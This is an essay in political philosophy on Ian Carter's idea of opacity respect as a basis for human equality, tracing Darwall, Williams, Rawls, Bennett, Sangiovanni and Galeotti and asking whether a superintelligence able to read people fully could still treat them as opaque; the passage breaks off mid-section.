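# Opacity respect and being fully legible to a superintelligence

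## What does it mean to respect someone by not looking inside?

Opacity respect is a way of respecting people by declining to assess how able they are. Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia, proposed it in 2011 as part of an answer to the old puzzle of what makes people equals when they differ in nearly every ability. Roughly, he argued that once someone has a certain minimum ability to reason, judge and govern herself, respecting her means taking her as she presents herself, as though her mind were opaque, and ignoring how far above that minimum she is. Carter had governments and citizens in mind. A superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task, might read people's capacities, motives and likely choices so well that they would be fully legible to it. It is unclear what treating them as opaque would then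 mean.

For example, a professor spends a term reading a student's essays and forms a fairly exact opinion of how she thinks. She follows other people's arguments well, rarely spots the weak premise in her own, and ranks about fifteenth in a class of twenty. The university pays him to form that opinion, and she could complain if he didn't. Some months later, they both speak at a public meeting about a bus route, which ends in a vote. Nothing he learned from marking her essays may count there. He can't ask the chair to give her three-quarters of a vote, or to cut her speaking time because she reasons less tightly than a classmate. He hasn't forgotten the mark or changed his mind about it, but he leaves it out of how he treats her at the meeting.

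### Two kinds of respect

The usual terms for the professor's two stances come from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 paper "Two Kinds of Respect". People say that everyone has a claim to respect simply as a person, but also that a person can deserve respect or fail to deserve it. These claims seem to contradict each other if respect is a single attitude, so Darwall distinguished two. As Lingle summarises them in *Rethinking Respect*, appraisal respect is a positive appraisal of a person or of her excellences of character, and it rises and falls with her merits. One can respect somebody as a philosopher, for example, or for her honesty. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something its appropriate weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. One can have it for the law, for a boundary, or for a decision one thinks foolish. A man who believes his sister is making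 a mistake in selling her house, but doesn't interfere, respects her decision without thinking well of it.

So the professor's marking goes with appraisal, and his conduct at the meeting goes with recognition. Lingle thinks this division is a little too tidy, because Darwall never explains why the two attitudes share a name, and the shared word starts to look like a pun. She treats the appraising kind as basic. In her central case, to respect someone is to value her perspective and so to be inclined to take it up. For example, a reader of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson works hard to see why Anderson thinks what she thinks, and finds her insights turning up in his own papers. Respectful treatment of everyone would then be derivative, a matter of behaving as someone with that regard behaves, whether or not one has it. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, reaches a similar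 ordering through history. He replaces Darwall's pair with hierarchical and egalitarian respect, takes the hierarchical meaning as fundamental, and credits the egalitarian one mainly to the Enlightenment, above all to Kant.

If either of them is right, respect normally comes in degrees, and equal respect is the exception that needs explaining. Recognition respect doesn't explain it by itself, because it requires the professor to give the right weight to some fact about the student without specifying which fact or how much weight. Suppose the fact is that she is an agent, someone who can reason, judge, plan and govern herself. These abilities (her agential capacities, a term Carter's work made common) come in degrees, and the professor has just spent a term measuring some of them. Perhaps the right weight also comes in degrees, and his restraint at the meeting is only good manners.

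Gilabert (2024), in a review titled *Basic Equality. By Paul Sagar*, states the common commitment that all human beings have a claim to equal respect and concern, whatever their race, gender, sexual orientation, economic position, or level of physical and psychological ability. Including psychological abilities is awkward, because they seem to be what makes a being worth respecting as a person in the first place.

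### Williams's dilemma

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the difficulty its classic form in his 1962 essay "The Idea of Equality", reprinted in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005). He begins with the statement that people are equal. This is plainly false if it means that they are equal in skill, intelligence, strength or virtue, and true but seemingly uninformative if it means only that they are all people. Williams thinks that even the weak reading has some use, as a reminder that members of a despised group also feel pain and affection. But he asks whether people are also alike in something more positive, something they can do, and the obvious candidate is a capacity for morality.

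Here he finds problems on both sides. If we look for the moral capacity among observable abilities, we find intelligence, sympathetic understanding and a measure of resoluteness. People also use these abilities outside morality, where everyone agrees that some have more of them than others. So an observable basis for equality varies from person to person, which makes it a poor one.

Kant avoids the variation by placing the capacity beyond observation. On his view, each person is a free and rational will, and equal respect is owed to that will rather than to any empirical ability that people have in different degrees. Williams calls this a secular analogue of the Christian thought that everyone is equally a child of God, but he thinks its drawbacks are too great. Such a self is obscure, and it doesn't fit how people actually treat one another as moral agents. The central example is holding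 someone responsible for what she did, which depends on observable matters. Courts consider fever, drink, threats and age, and they find people responsible to different degrees. If the equal rational self makes no difference to responsibility, it is hard to see where it would make one.

Any theory of equal respect has to overcome the problem that people differ in every ability we can observe, while the one thing they have equally can't be observed.

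Williams also shows why this variation is dangerous as well as inconvenient. People who treat a group badly rarely present doing so as a moral principle. Very often they have persuaded themselves that its members have the relevant human capacities to a lesser degree. Deciding how to treat people by their degree of capacity has a bad record, and it would be odd to base equality on capacities that vary without explaining why nobody may assess how much of them each person has.

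Williams's solution is to base respect on something other than ability. He imagines a man who spends his life trying to build a machine that could not possibly work. From a technical point of view he is a failed inventor, but from what Williams calls the human point of view he is a man who wanted to be a successful one, and his years of effort matter. Similarly, one can regard someone solely as a plumber or a junior executive, or as a person who holds that title with pride, unwillingly, or for want of anything better. Respect requires trying to see the world, including the title, from the other person's side. Williams adds that this can't be enough, since the most degraded people may have come to see themselves just as their exploiters do. One must also not suppress or destroy a person's consciousness of what she is doing.

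It is an attractive picture, and it runs in nearly the opposite direction from Carter's. Williams asks people to go further in, past the label to the purposes behind it, where Carter asks them to stop at the surface. They agree that a person's rank should not dictate the basic attitude one takes to her. But Williams gives everyone an equal claim to the effort of understanding, and he says expressly that the view one arrives at will not be the same for everybody. That leaves equal standing, the thing the student has at the public meeting, without much underneath it. (An observer with unlimited powers of understanding would also satisfy the demand for effort very easily, which ought to make one wonder whether the demand is all there is to respect.)

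### Rawls's circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls bases equality on something observable and tries to stop that basis from varying between people. He argues that equal justice is owed to moral persons, who are capable of having a conception of their own good, expressed in a plan of life, and a sense of justice, a normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice, at least to a certain minimum degree. Rawls knows that people differ in how much of these capacities they have, but he holds that the differences don't matter as long as people have enough.

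Points inside a circle lie at different distances from its center, but none is more inside than another. Rawls calls being inside a range property, one that a thing either has or lacks depending on whether it falls within a certain range of something that comes in degrees. Moral personality is meant to work this way, with the minimum of agential capacities as its threshold. A greater than usual capacity for justice, such as a gift for applying principles to hard cases, is a natural asset like any other. It may properly bring someone the benefits attached to a judge's office, under Rawls's rule that inequalities must also work to the advantage of the worst off, but it brings no larger share of basic liberty.

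Rawls sets the minimum low. He counts the potential for moral personality as well as its exercise, so infants are covered. He thinks only scattered individuals lack this potential, not any race or recognised group, and that withholding justice even from them would be unwise in practice because the risk to just institutions would be too great. He grants that the idea is vague at the edges, but points out that this is no reason to give people rights in proportion to their ability.

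Carter accepts most of this but finds two things missing. The first is a reason to care about the circle at all. Every point inside it also has a distance from the centre, about 0.22 for one of the points above and 0.95 for the other, and these distances are as real as the fact of being inside. Why should status depend on whether someone has enough capacity, rather than on how much she has?

We also need a reason to ignore the distance once the circle matters. A university can coherently require a minimum grade for admission and then award scholarships by grade, so that both the threshold and the degree count. A state could in principle treat citizenship the same way, with basic rights for everyone over the threshold and extra rights for those further above it. John Stuart Mill did propose extra votes for the better educated. Ruling out such a system requires an argument against counting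 the degree, in addition to the argument for counting the threshold.

Rawls responds to both points. He thinks the conception of justice itself picks out the right range property, since the parties to his imagined founding agreement are described as equal moral persons. He also suspects that people only think varying abilities must lead to unequal rights because they have in mind a theory such as utilitarianism, on which they must maximise something and so look for whoever produces most of it. His own theory maximises nothing. But the founding agreement assumes that its parties are equal, so it can hardly be the reason for believing that they are. And a theory can give more to those with greater abilities without maximising anything, for example by following the Aristotelian maxim of treating equal cases equally and unequal cases unequally. Rawls writes that none of this "is literally argument"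 and offers it as the natural completion of his theory.

### Carter's construction

Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, supplies the missing argument. He starts with what respect for an agent involves and derives equality from it, rather than first showing that people are equal and then concluding that they have a claim to equal respect.

Carter takes from Rawls the idea of a scale with a threshold. A being is a moral agent if its agential capacities reach the minimum, and above the minimum they vary. Carter claims that there is something disrespectful about assessing the capacities that make someone an agent. Respect for her as an agent therefore includes what he calls evaluative abstinence, a refusal to assess how far above the minimum she is compared with others. Someone who abstains takes an external perspective. He treats her as a person who makes choices and claims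 and answers for them, and he takes her underlying capacities as given. She is opaque to him in the sense that he doesn't look behind what she presents. Carter explains why looking is disrespectful through a notion of outward dignity, the standing a person has by not being exposed to certain kinds of appraisal.

*Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), Annalisa Costella's interview with Carter for the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*, covers the same material more informally. In it, Carter describes opacity respect as "refusing to 'look inside'" people and explains why Rawls needs it. A reason for focusing on the range property must not itself rest on equality, or the justification is circular. Respect for agents is supposed to be a reason independent of equality.

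If it works, it fills both gaps. The threshold matters because an observer who declines to look further knows only that this being is an agent. The degree of agency above the threshold doesn't matter because measuring it would require the assessment that respect forbids. Everyone is then equal because they all share the one property that remains visible.

Carter's opacity respect applies only to people above the threshold. Refusing to find out what a two-year-old or a patient with advanced dementia can understand doesn't show her respect, because looking after her properly depends on finding out. Somebody therefore has to be satisfied that a person is above the threshold, which itself takes a small look inside. Rawls's practical advice is to presume that everyone is above it unless there is strong evidence otherwise, and a society that does this will seldom have to check.

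Even above the threshold, a person can claim this kind of respect only if she is an agent and her relation to the observer is one in which it is right to see her simply as an agent. The second condition is why she can claim it in a public meeting but not in a seminar, where a teacher who refused to assess his students would be failing at his job. Similarly, a doctor who tests a patient's memory after a stroke does her no wrong, and friends benefit from knowing each other's weaknesses and making allowances for them. Carter cares most about the relation between a state and its citizens, where he thinks opacity is appropriate.

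In the interview, however, he says that opacity respect seems appropriate in contexts where people should be treated as equals. If that were his definition of the right contexts, his account would be circular in the way he found Rawls's to be, because equality would rest on a respect that applies wherever equality does. The 2011 condition avoids this as long as there is an independent way of saying which relations call for seeing someone simply as an agent. For the state, one can probably do this by pointing to what a state is for, or to the fact that citizens, unlike patients, never submitted themselves for assessment. For relations that nobody has had before, an independent account would be harder to find.

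Ten years later, Carter (2021) refined the formula in *Basic Equality Revisited*, describing respect as abstaining from *acting on* assessments of people's basic agential capacities when they are above the minimum. This is easier for the professor, who has already made the assessment, than a demand never to make it. Carter also answers critics who think that a range property is a pretence that covers up real differences. He replies that range properties are a common higher-level feature of social life that depends on lower-level facts, and that one can have good reasons to attend only to the higher level without denying that the lower one exists. Legal adulthood would be an example. A man of nineteen and a man of sixty are equally adults, and there are reasons for contract law to treat them alike even though everybody knows they differ in age. Carter adds that societies construct a person's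 moral or political status, and that they ought to make it depend on the range property and not directly on the underlying degrees of capacity.

This puts Carter between the two horns of Williams's dilemma. He insists that only an empirical property can ground equal status, which rules out Kant's unobservable self. The property he chooses is empirical but doesn't vary among those who have it. Williams would probably ask why anyone should look at that property instead of the ones that do vary. Carter's argument then depends on the claim that looking at the others is disrespectful. If that claim fails, he has only redescribed Rawls's circle.

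### The opacity test

If equality rests on opacity respect, then it can't be right to pursue equality by violating opacity respect. Carter uses this to test theories of distributive justice. Egalitarians have long argued over whether a just society should equalise income, welfare, opportunities, abilities or something else. Carter accepts only answers that a state could carry out without assessing, or taking into account, how much agential capacity its citizens have.

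Many egalitarian theories conflict with opacity respect. Some versions of luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck, count low native ability as bad luck and would compensate for it. Some versions of the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen founded and which judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be, would equalise basic human capabilities directly. If the abilities in question are among those that make someone an agent, both policies require officials to find out who has less of them. The theories compatible with opacity respect concentrate on things outside the person. Rawls's theory distributes rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and the left-libertarian Hillel Steiner's would equalise freedom from interference. Carter told Costella that these results surprised him, because he had thought of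 himself as closer to luck egalitarianism than to Rawls.

The test is narrower than it may sound because it covers only agential capacities, which don't include eyesight or the use of one's legs. A council that pays for a wheelchair ramp has assessed a resident's mobility, not her ability to reason and run her own life.

A distinction between direct and indirect policies narrows it further. A direct policy responds to people's levels of ability. The clearest example would be a policy of testing how well applicants reason and plan, and paying those who score below some mark. An indirect policy may leave the less able better off without anyone measuring their abilities. The usual example is universal basic income, a regular payment of the same sum to everyone. Suppose a country where the average income is 40,000 pays each adult 10,000 a year and funds it with a flat tax of 25 per cent. Someone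 who earns 12,000 pays 3,000 in tax and comes out 7,000 ahead, while someone who earns 60,000 pays 15,000 and comes out 5,000 behind. If people with weaker agential capacities tend to earn less, money flows towards them without any record of their abilities.

The indirect policy is less targeted. It does nothing extra for a person who earns a decent wage but manages it badly because planning is hard for her. Sen objected to distributing resources for this reason, that people differ in what they can do with them. Carter would accept this flaw to avoid having the office.

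Gabriel Wollner, a political philosopher sympathetic to luck egalitarianism, argues that if opacity respect rules out compensating people for bad luck in their abilities, we should reject it and base equality simply on being human. Carter answers that this either favours one species arbitrarily or includes too much. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that a theory of what makes people equals has to settle what they should have equal amounts of. Carter told Costella that he was sure he disagreed with this but was still trying to work out why. The test is therefore only as strong as the case for putting respect first. Someone who is more certain that people with poor natural abilities deserve compensation than that assessing them is an insult has no reason to accept the test.

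### An observer that already knows

In Carter's picture, a state starts out not knowing how well its citizens reason. To find out, a tax office, for example, would have to design tests and summon people to take them, so respecting citizens' opacity mostly means not going to that trouble. A superintelligence that talked with people daily, or managed services they relied on, might not start out ignorant in this way. After a few conversations, it could have a good estimate of someone's judgment and self-control as a by-product of understanding what she was asking for. It would be in the professor's position towards everyone, but able to grade them much more finely, and there is no precedent to settle whether its relation to them is more like a teacher's, a doctor's or a government's.

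Whether a superintelligence that can fully read people can still show them opacity respect depends on what that respect forbids. If it forbids forming an assessment of them, the superintelligence may fail before it acts. If it forbids only acting on the assessment, the superintelligence might succeed, provided that something that knows so much can keep the knowledge out of its decisions.

A superintelligence's knowledge alone might do the damage, however well it behaved. P. F. Strawson described an objective attitude, in which one regards a person as a thing to be managed, treated or trained and no longer as someone to reason with or hold to account. An engineer properly takes that attitude to a bridge, and knows its tolerances very well. If a superintelligence knew people equally well, and could predict what each of them would say to any argument it might offer, would that be enough to make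 them objects of management?

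## Why would looking inside someone be disrespectful?

Carter's argument depends on the claim that assessing people's agential capacities is disrespectful, but most assessments aren't. A driving examiner doesn't disrespect a nervous candidate by failing him. Carter therefore has to explain, without assuming that people are equals, why assessing how well someone reasons and governs herself is different.

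### Two kinds of dignity

Many philosophers follow Kant in saying that people have dignity because they are agents. Carter accepts this in his 2011 paper, but this view doesn't explain why anyone should refrain from assessing agency. Someone who values violins usually wants to know how good each one is, and someone who values agency might likewise be curious about who has the most.

Carter therefore adds outward dignity, which he takes from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. Kolnai's essay "Dignity" (1976) describes a quality of bearing made up of composure, restraint, reserve and a certain distance from others. A person can lose it without losing any ability. Suppose a minister gives a moving speech at a memorial, and a technical fault puts his script on the screen behind him, with "pause" and "look up here" between the sentences. He may have meant every word, but the audience is now watching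 his delivery and can't easily go back to listening to him.

Carter also draws on Thomas Nagel's "Concealment and Exposure" (1998), which argues that people need to keep much of what passes through their minds out of public view, including much that isn't shameful. Two colleagues who dislike each other would struggle to work together if they had to acknowledge it whenever they met. Nagel doesn't regard their politeness as deceit, because everybody knows the convention.

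Carter applies this to agency. A person's car, or her French, is something she has, and observers can think poorly of it and still see her as its owner. Her agential capacities are different because they are what the agent consists of. Suppose a woman refuses an offer for her house, and an official explains that she is tired, gives too little weight to money she will receive later, and is fixated on the price her neighbour got. Each of these may be true, but together they make her refusal look like the product of several conditions rather than her own decision. Carter thinks that assessing these capacities lets observers explain agency away. To treat her as an agent, they have to let her appear as one, which means taking the refusal as hers and answering it.

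### Does the argument assume equality?

Carter claims that his reason for not looking inside someone doesn't come from equality. We can test this with a case that involves no comparison between people. Suppose a lighthouse keeper's employer studies his reasoning closely and explains each of his decisions by some quirk of it, but never compares him with anyone. This seems demeaning, and the keeper's rank makes no difference to that. So far, the case supports Carter's claim.

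Outward dignity is compatible with hierarchy. Courtiers might think it outrageous to discuss how well the king reasons but normal to discuss how well his cook does. The composure and distance Kolnai describes also fit a king better than a cook. Carter needs to explain why every agent above the threshold has a claim to this protection, and not only the impressive ones.

Carter can reply that the courtier, who wants to reserve protection from assessment for the better agents, must first find out who they are. That means assessing everyone, including the people he admits it would be wrong to assess, so he can't draw his line without doing what he condemns. This reply is ingenious, but it works only against someone who doesn't already know people's capacities. An observer that had learned them while doing something else could sort people without further inquiry. Carter's later formulation forbids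 acting on such assessments, but the courtier will say that only good reasoners deserve that restraint.

Carter could then reply that reasons are general. If breaking someone's agency down into its component capacities insults them as an agent, it insults every agent, just as a rule against hitting people covers the weak without a theory of equality. That seems fair, though it assumes that people have a claim against this treatment simply because they are agents, regardless of how capable they are. This is a weaker assumption than equality, but someone who doubts equality has no particular reason to accept it.

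Explaining a person also differs from grading her. A score of 62 for judgment doesn't explain why she refused the offer, and an explanation of the refusal needn't rank her against anybody. The house-sale example shows what is wrong with explaining someone, whereas equality requires that grades not count. Carter could answer that no one can grade a person's judgment properly without examining how she reaches her conclusions, and that knowing her grade encourages others to use it to explain her views. This reply is plausible if the ranking is public, but much less so if the observer keeps it private.

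Critics also doubt that opacity respect can explain why people should be treated as equals, since it is so often out of place. In the seminar paper *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, Carter (2022) replies that the contexts in which it is right to abstain from assessing people's capacities "also happen to be" those in which people tend to favour equal treatment. This match is good evidence only if we can identify those contexts without thinking about equality. An exam hall and a polling station are easy to classify. A dairy run as a workers' cooperative would be harder, because its members vote as equals on which of them has the judgment to run it.

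中村 (2022), in *平等の基礎としての自尊心の柔軟性* ("The Flexibility of Self-Respect as the Basis of Equality"), argues that Carter doesn't explain clearly enough why others must treat a person as opaque. 中村 proposes instead that the person does the concealing. People can shape their self-respect around their own ideals, so someone can respect herself as a moral person equal to others rather than as the fifteenth-best reasoner in a class of twenty. To protect that appearance, she hides how able she is, and others should treat her accordingly.

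This gives the duty a familiar source, since we avoid remarking on a man's wig for a similar reason. But it depends on how people want to appear. A chess prodigy whose self-respect rests on out-thinking everyone may be eager to be assessed. And people who hide their abilities to appear as equals already care about equality, so this ground is less independent of equality than the one Carter claims.

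### Abstaining as part of being equals

Bennett (2018), in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, gives up on independence. He takes the importance of equality for granted and asks what relating to someone as an equal involves. His test case is a sentence that requires a serious repeat offender to take a drug that makes him less likely to harm people. The man isn't insane, and psychologists have independently judged him dangerous. The requirement is ongoing, but the authorities can review it if his circumstances change.

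Bennett objects to such a sentence because anyone who prescribes the drug must be guided by knowledge of how this man's moral capacities differ from other people's, and equal respect rules out acting on that knowledge. Equal respect gives what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even good ones. Bennett agrees that protecting future victims is a proper aim for a state, and he doesn't object to coercion as such. He doesn't rely on a right over one's own body, because he thinks the state may treat someone who refuses a harmless cure for a deadly infectious disease. Nor does he rely on a right to an undisturbed mind, because its defenders would have to explain what is so different about coffee and alcohol.

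Carter mostly describes what respectful people disregard. Bennett adds that, for practical purposes, they interpret what a person says and does as coming from someone with at least the threshold level of thought and self-government. They therefore give her a hearing and some initial credibility without asking for her credentials, and they can also criticise her when she falls short of what someone at the threshold could manage.

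Bennett's main reason for abstaining from assessing other people comes from shared activity. Suppose two neighbours organise a street party, and one agrees to choose the music. The other doubts his taste, looks into what he played at his last three parties, and arranges for him to come across a better list. The music may improve, but the neighbour who agreed to choose it is no longer making his own contribution. Part of the value of doing something together is that each person decides what to contribute, which requires the others to refrain, up to a point, from asking whether it will be any good. Bennett suggests that trust may be similar, since someone who is calculating whether a friend is trustworthy has arguably already stopped trusting him.

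On this view, disrespect damages something between people, whether or not it affects the mind of the person being assessed. Bennett concludes that criminal sentences should depend mainly on the type of offence, and that there should be a strong presumption against compulsory drugs that alter behaviour.

One objection is that courts routinely look inside people, asking whether a defendant acted intentionally, whether someone threatened her, or whether medication had removed her control. Bennett replies that these questions establish what she did and what she has to answer for, which takes her agency seriously. An inquiry violates opacity respect when it concerns how far above the threshold she is and how likely she is to use her capacities well.

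Parole is a harder case for Bennett. Parole boards predict what prisoners will do and keep some of them in prison because of the prediction. Bennett says that predicting behaviour may be compatible with respect if it doesn't lead to imposed treatment, and that a compulsory anger-management course, unlike a drug, at least engages a person's reason. But keeping someone in prison is also an imposition, and it doesn't engage his reason. Bennett acknowledges that the problem needs a longer answer. One consistent answer would be that risk-based parole is disrespectful too, and that societies tolerate it for safety.

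Bennett also considers relationships in which people are expected to look inside one another, such as friendship, teaching and therapy. He gives three possible explanations for why this isn't disrespectful and doesn't choose between them. People may waive their claim to opacity by consenting, the requirement to respect opacity may be weaker within families and similar relationships, or it may apply only between a state and its citizens.

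His justification is easier to accept than Carter's for anyone who already values equal relationships. But it gives other people no reason to accept the duty, and it makes the duty depend on the relationship between the two parties.

### A person's sense of self

Andrea Sangiovanni's *Humanity without Dignity* (2017) gives a third reason. Galeotti's *How We Are Morally Equal* (2018) sets out and criticises this argument. Sangiovanni starts from ways of treating people as inferiors, such as stigmatising them, treating them as children or using them as mere instruments. He thinks these share a kind of cruelty, which attacks someone's capacity to develop and maintain an integral sense of self by exploiting her vulnerability. People need some control over how they present themselves, and exposure leaves them open to this cruelty, so respect involves keeping a distance.

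Sangiovanni's opacity covers more than Carter's. Carter asks observers to disregard only how much agential capacity someone has, while Sangiovanni also asks them to treat who she is, what she has done and where she comes from as irrelevant, unless she authorises otherwise.

Galeotti objects that the problem of variation returns. Young children haven't yet developed a sense of self, some people with severe disabilities may never have one, and other adults vary in how divided or alienated they are. She thinks Sangiovanni should adopt the range property that he dismisses. People who see someone humiliated become indignant on her behalf without first testing how rich her sense of self is. They presume that she has one, and this presumption gives everybody equal standing.

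Galeotti's other objection is that opacity can itself be insulting. When doctors and nurses read a hospital patient's records, take her temperature and blood pressure, and discuss her case without speaking to her, she is thoroughly opaque to them as a person with her own point of view. Most people would find this demeaning. Diners who treat servants as statues don't pry into their lives, but they insult them in the same way. Galeotti points out that ruling groups have often kept women, the poor and minorities down by not seeing them at all. She fears that setting aside a person's sex, colour or religion as irrelevant may keep them invisible. She wants respect to recognise the individual as she is, neither despite her particular identity nor because of it.

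This is a bigger problem for Sangiovanni than for Carter, who can let people make their identities as visible as they like and needn't claim that respect consists only of opacity. Bennett's account also explains what the hospital staff did wrong, since they never gave the patient a hearing. Galeotti herself thinks that opacity and recognition are compatible if people decide what to show and what to hide. Irrera's *Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution* likewise draws on a critical reading of both Carter and Galeotti to argue that institutions should respond to minorities' claims about language, ethnicity or religion and acknowledge the moral authority of those who make them.

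Galeotti's reading of Sangiovanni shows a further weakness in his justification for opacity. She calls opacity a kind of precommitment, a way to avoid temptations that would arise if people saw one another too clearly. An observer that felt no temptation to be cruel wouldn't need this precaution. It might even do better by looking, since knowing which remark would crush someone could help it avoid making that remark.

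### Two philosophers who reject the conclusion

Wollner gives up opacity respect to keep compensation for weak abilities, while Carter gives up that compensation to keep opacity respect. The logic is equally good either way. Carter discusses this exchange with Costella in the interview and says he prefers his own position because he hasn't yet seen a convincing alternative account of what makes people equal. Other luck egalitarians deny that opacity respect and compensation for weak abilities are incompatible.

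One advantage of Wollner's own basis for equality, being human, is that it doesn't come in degrees. An observer could learn everything about a person's abilities and still find her as human as everyone else. But this basis gives the observer no reason not to assess her, and Carter's complaint that it arbitrarily favours one species would be more pressing if the observer belonged to no species.

Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, doubts that anyone has found a sound basis for equality. "What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?" (1999) raises the difficulty that Carter later found in Rawls's circle, and any threshold on the scale of capacities seems arbitrary to Arneson. A sceptic of this kind could accept everything Carter says about insult and still object that declining to measure people's capacities doesn't make them equal.

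Carter's later view, that societies construct a person's status, gives him a partial answer. The parcels have weights whether or not anyone weighs them, but there may be no such fact about how many votes a person's reasoning entitles her to. A society decides that, and it can have good reasons to decide without measuring anyone's reasoning. This answer works well for votes and legal rights, but less well for how much a person's suffering or survival matters, which most people think no society gets to decide.

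### The state and the philanthropist

Christopher Nathan's "Bureaucratic respectful equality" makes two objections to Carter's account, one of which is that it is weaker than he supposed if the duty of opacity binds only the state. Suppose the state may not test how well people plan their lives and send money to the poor planners, but a rich woman sets up a foundation that uses the same tests and sends out the same letters. The duty wouldn't apply to her, and people could privately pursue any kind of equality they like.

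Alternatively, Carter could say that in pursuing equality she acts on the state's behalf and shares its duties. But then anyone who helps a less able neighbour for egalitarian reasons would also be acting for the state, and Carter's account would forbid many of the ordinary assessments people make of one another. A man who noticed that his neighbour gets muddled by forms couldn't offer to help with a tax return for that reason. Nathan thinks this is close to absurd.

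Carter's *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019) distinguishes two interpretations of opacity respect. On a "state only" account, it is required only in relations between the state and its citizens. On a "twofold" account, individuals must show opacity respect for one another's basic agential capacities, and the state must show it for certain non-basic agential capacities too. Basic capacities are those that make someone a moral agent. Non-basic ones would presumably include skill with numbers, which someone can lack and still be fully an agent.

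On the state-only account, Nathan's first point is true but isn't an objection. The foundation doesn't violate opacity respect, though it may be objectionable in other ways, and neither does the helpful neighbour. However, nothing in the argument from outward dignity is specific to states. If the letter from the tax office takes the recipient's agency apart, it's hard to see why the same letter from a foundation doesn't. A defender would have to find the difference in the state's power, or in its claim to speak for everybody.

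On the twofold account, the foundation does wrong if planning one's life is a basic capacity, as it seems to be. The neighbour may still notice the trouble with forms, but the tax office may not base anyone's payments on it. This fits the argument from dignity better and leaves most of everyday life intact. But someone has to draw the line between basic and non-basic capacities, and many cases will be contestable. Trouble with forms, for example, might be a weakness with figures or a sign of poor judgment generally.

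### When the observer isn't an equal

A state isn't its citizens' equal, since it can imprison them, but Carter thinks it still owes them opacity. His argument therefore doesn't require the two parties to have equal standing. If a superintelligence ruled people, or did a large part of a government's work, it would be in the position Carter had in mind for the state, so it would have the duty even on the state-only account. If it only advised people privately, it would have no such duty on that account. The twofold account might still apply to it as it does to individuals, at least where basic capacities are concerned. Carter wrote that account for human beings, but the insult it is meant to prevent doesn't depend on the observer's species.

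But it isn't obvious that being seen through by a vastly superior being is an insult. Many religious people believe that God knows exactly how weak their judgment is, and few of them think he disrespects them by knowing it. Nagel's case for concealment also concerns people who have to live and work together, so it would have less force for an observer outside ordinary social life. Carter could reply that his duty applies only in relations where people should be seen simply as agents, and that believers don't think God should see them that way, since they look to him as a child looks to a parent. Whether the duty applied to a superintelligence would then depend largely on whether it was more like a parent or a government.

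The comparison with parents raises a harder problem, because opacity respect protects only those above the threshold. A superintelligence might reason so much better than people do that the difference between a gifted adult and a six-year-old looked trivial to it. It could then accept all of Carter's argument and place the threshold above every human being. Arneson's complaint that thresholds are arbitrary would be awkward here, since someone would have to explain to the superintelligence why the line belongs where humans have put it. Carter's best reply is probably that a being is above the threshold if it makes choices and claims and can answer for them. People do this even if a superintelligence does it much better, just as a club player plays chess even though a grandmaster plays it better.

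Sangiovanni's reason for opacity respect applies less easily to a superintelligence. In a passage that Galeotti quotes, he connects self-presentation with a desire for "recognition of that perspective by others similarly placed", and a superintelligence isn't similarly placed. A woman might care very much how her colleagues see her but hardly at all how a machine does, unless the machine could tell them.

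Bennett's reason for abstaining is the most restricted, because it rests on what equals owe one another. He extends it to democratic states because they represent the people as a whole. When such a state imposes a drug on an offender because of what it knows about his psychology, it damages relations among the citizens. The same argument would apply to a superintelligence that sentenced offenders for a democracy, because the citizens would be treating one of their own this way through it. If the superintelligence ruled in its own right, it would represent nobody and would have no relationship of equals with the offender to damage.

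Even then, Bennett's argument would give it an indirect reason to hold back. People living under such a ruler might find it harder to deal with one another as equals if its decisions showed how it rated each of them. For example, if it gave a curfew only to adults with poor self-control, employers and landlords would soon learn to infer who had poor self-control from the curfews. A ruler that cared about people's relations with one another would have a reason to give everyone the same curfew, or none.

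## Is the duty not to know, or not to use what one knows?

A man files a claim at a county court. The clerk has an old file on him containing a psychologist's report on how well he reasons and plans. She could open the file out of curiosity. If she has seen the report, she could take less trouble over his claim because she expects him to have muddled it, or she could tell the usher his scores. She can do any one of these without the other two. If the file falls open as she lifts it, she learns the scores without prying, and she can still serve him like everyone else and keep quiet. A colleague who repeats gossip about the report discloses its contents without having looked at it.

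The duty to treat someone as opaque can be a duty not to look, not to use what one sees, or not to disclose it. People seldom need to separate these duties, because someone who doesn't pry usually has nothing to use or disclose, but the distinction matters for an observer that can't help seeing.

### What Carter requires

Carter's phrase "evaluative abstinence" suggests a duty not to look, but his 2011 paper adds a qualification that Bennett treats as important. When we do perceive how people's capacities vary, Carter writes, "we refuse to let such perceptions count as among the reasons motivating our treatment". So the first paper already contained his later formula about not acting on assessments. Bennett's explanation is that we don't have voluntary control over what we know. Nobody can decide to stop knowing something, or avoid noticing that a neighbour has contradicted himself.

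Carter's basic requirement is therefore the duty not to use what one knows, and it applies however much one has seen. It is less clear how much of a duty not to look remains. The clerk can't help knowing what she has read, but that doesn't excuse her for opening the file, because she could have chosen not to.

Bennett seems to waver. He writes that it might be permissible to learn how an offender's moral capacities differ from other people's, and that equal respect rules out only acting on that knowledge. Later he objects to chemical castration because it involves inquiries that undermine the offender's status as an equal. Another of his remarks can reconcile the two passages. He says that such inquiries undermine equality as long as their results help to determine how to treat the person. On this reading, a psychologist who examines a prisoner to choose a drug for him has begun to use what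 she finds, while a criminologist who asks the same questions for a study and then destroys the names has not.

On this reading, the duty not to look is mostly a precaution. Bennett also suggests that people need it because the capacities in question are the same ones that qualify a person for respect, so someone who knows how much of these capacities each person has will find it hard to regard the amounts as irrelevant.

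### Orders and tact

Bennett takes the form of the duty not to use from Raz's account of authority. Suppose he tells his daughter to do the dishes. On Raz's view, if he has authority over her, his order is an exclusionary reason, because it replaces her own weighing of what to do. An order that only added weight to one side would work differently. If she valued finishing her chapter at 5 and having clean dishes at 2, an order worth 4 would make the dishes win by 6 to 5, but they would still lose to a film that she valued at 7. When the order is exclusionary, it doesn't matter how good the film is.

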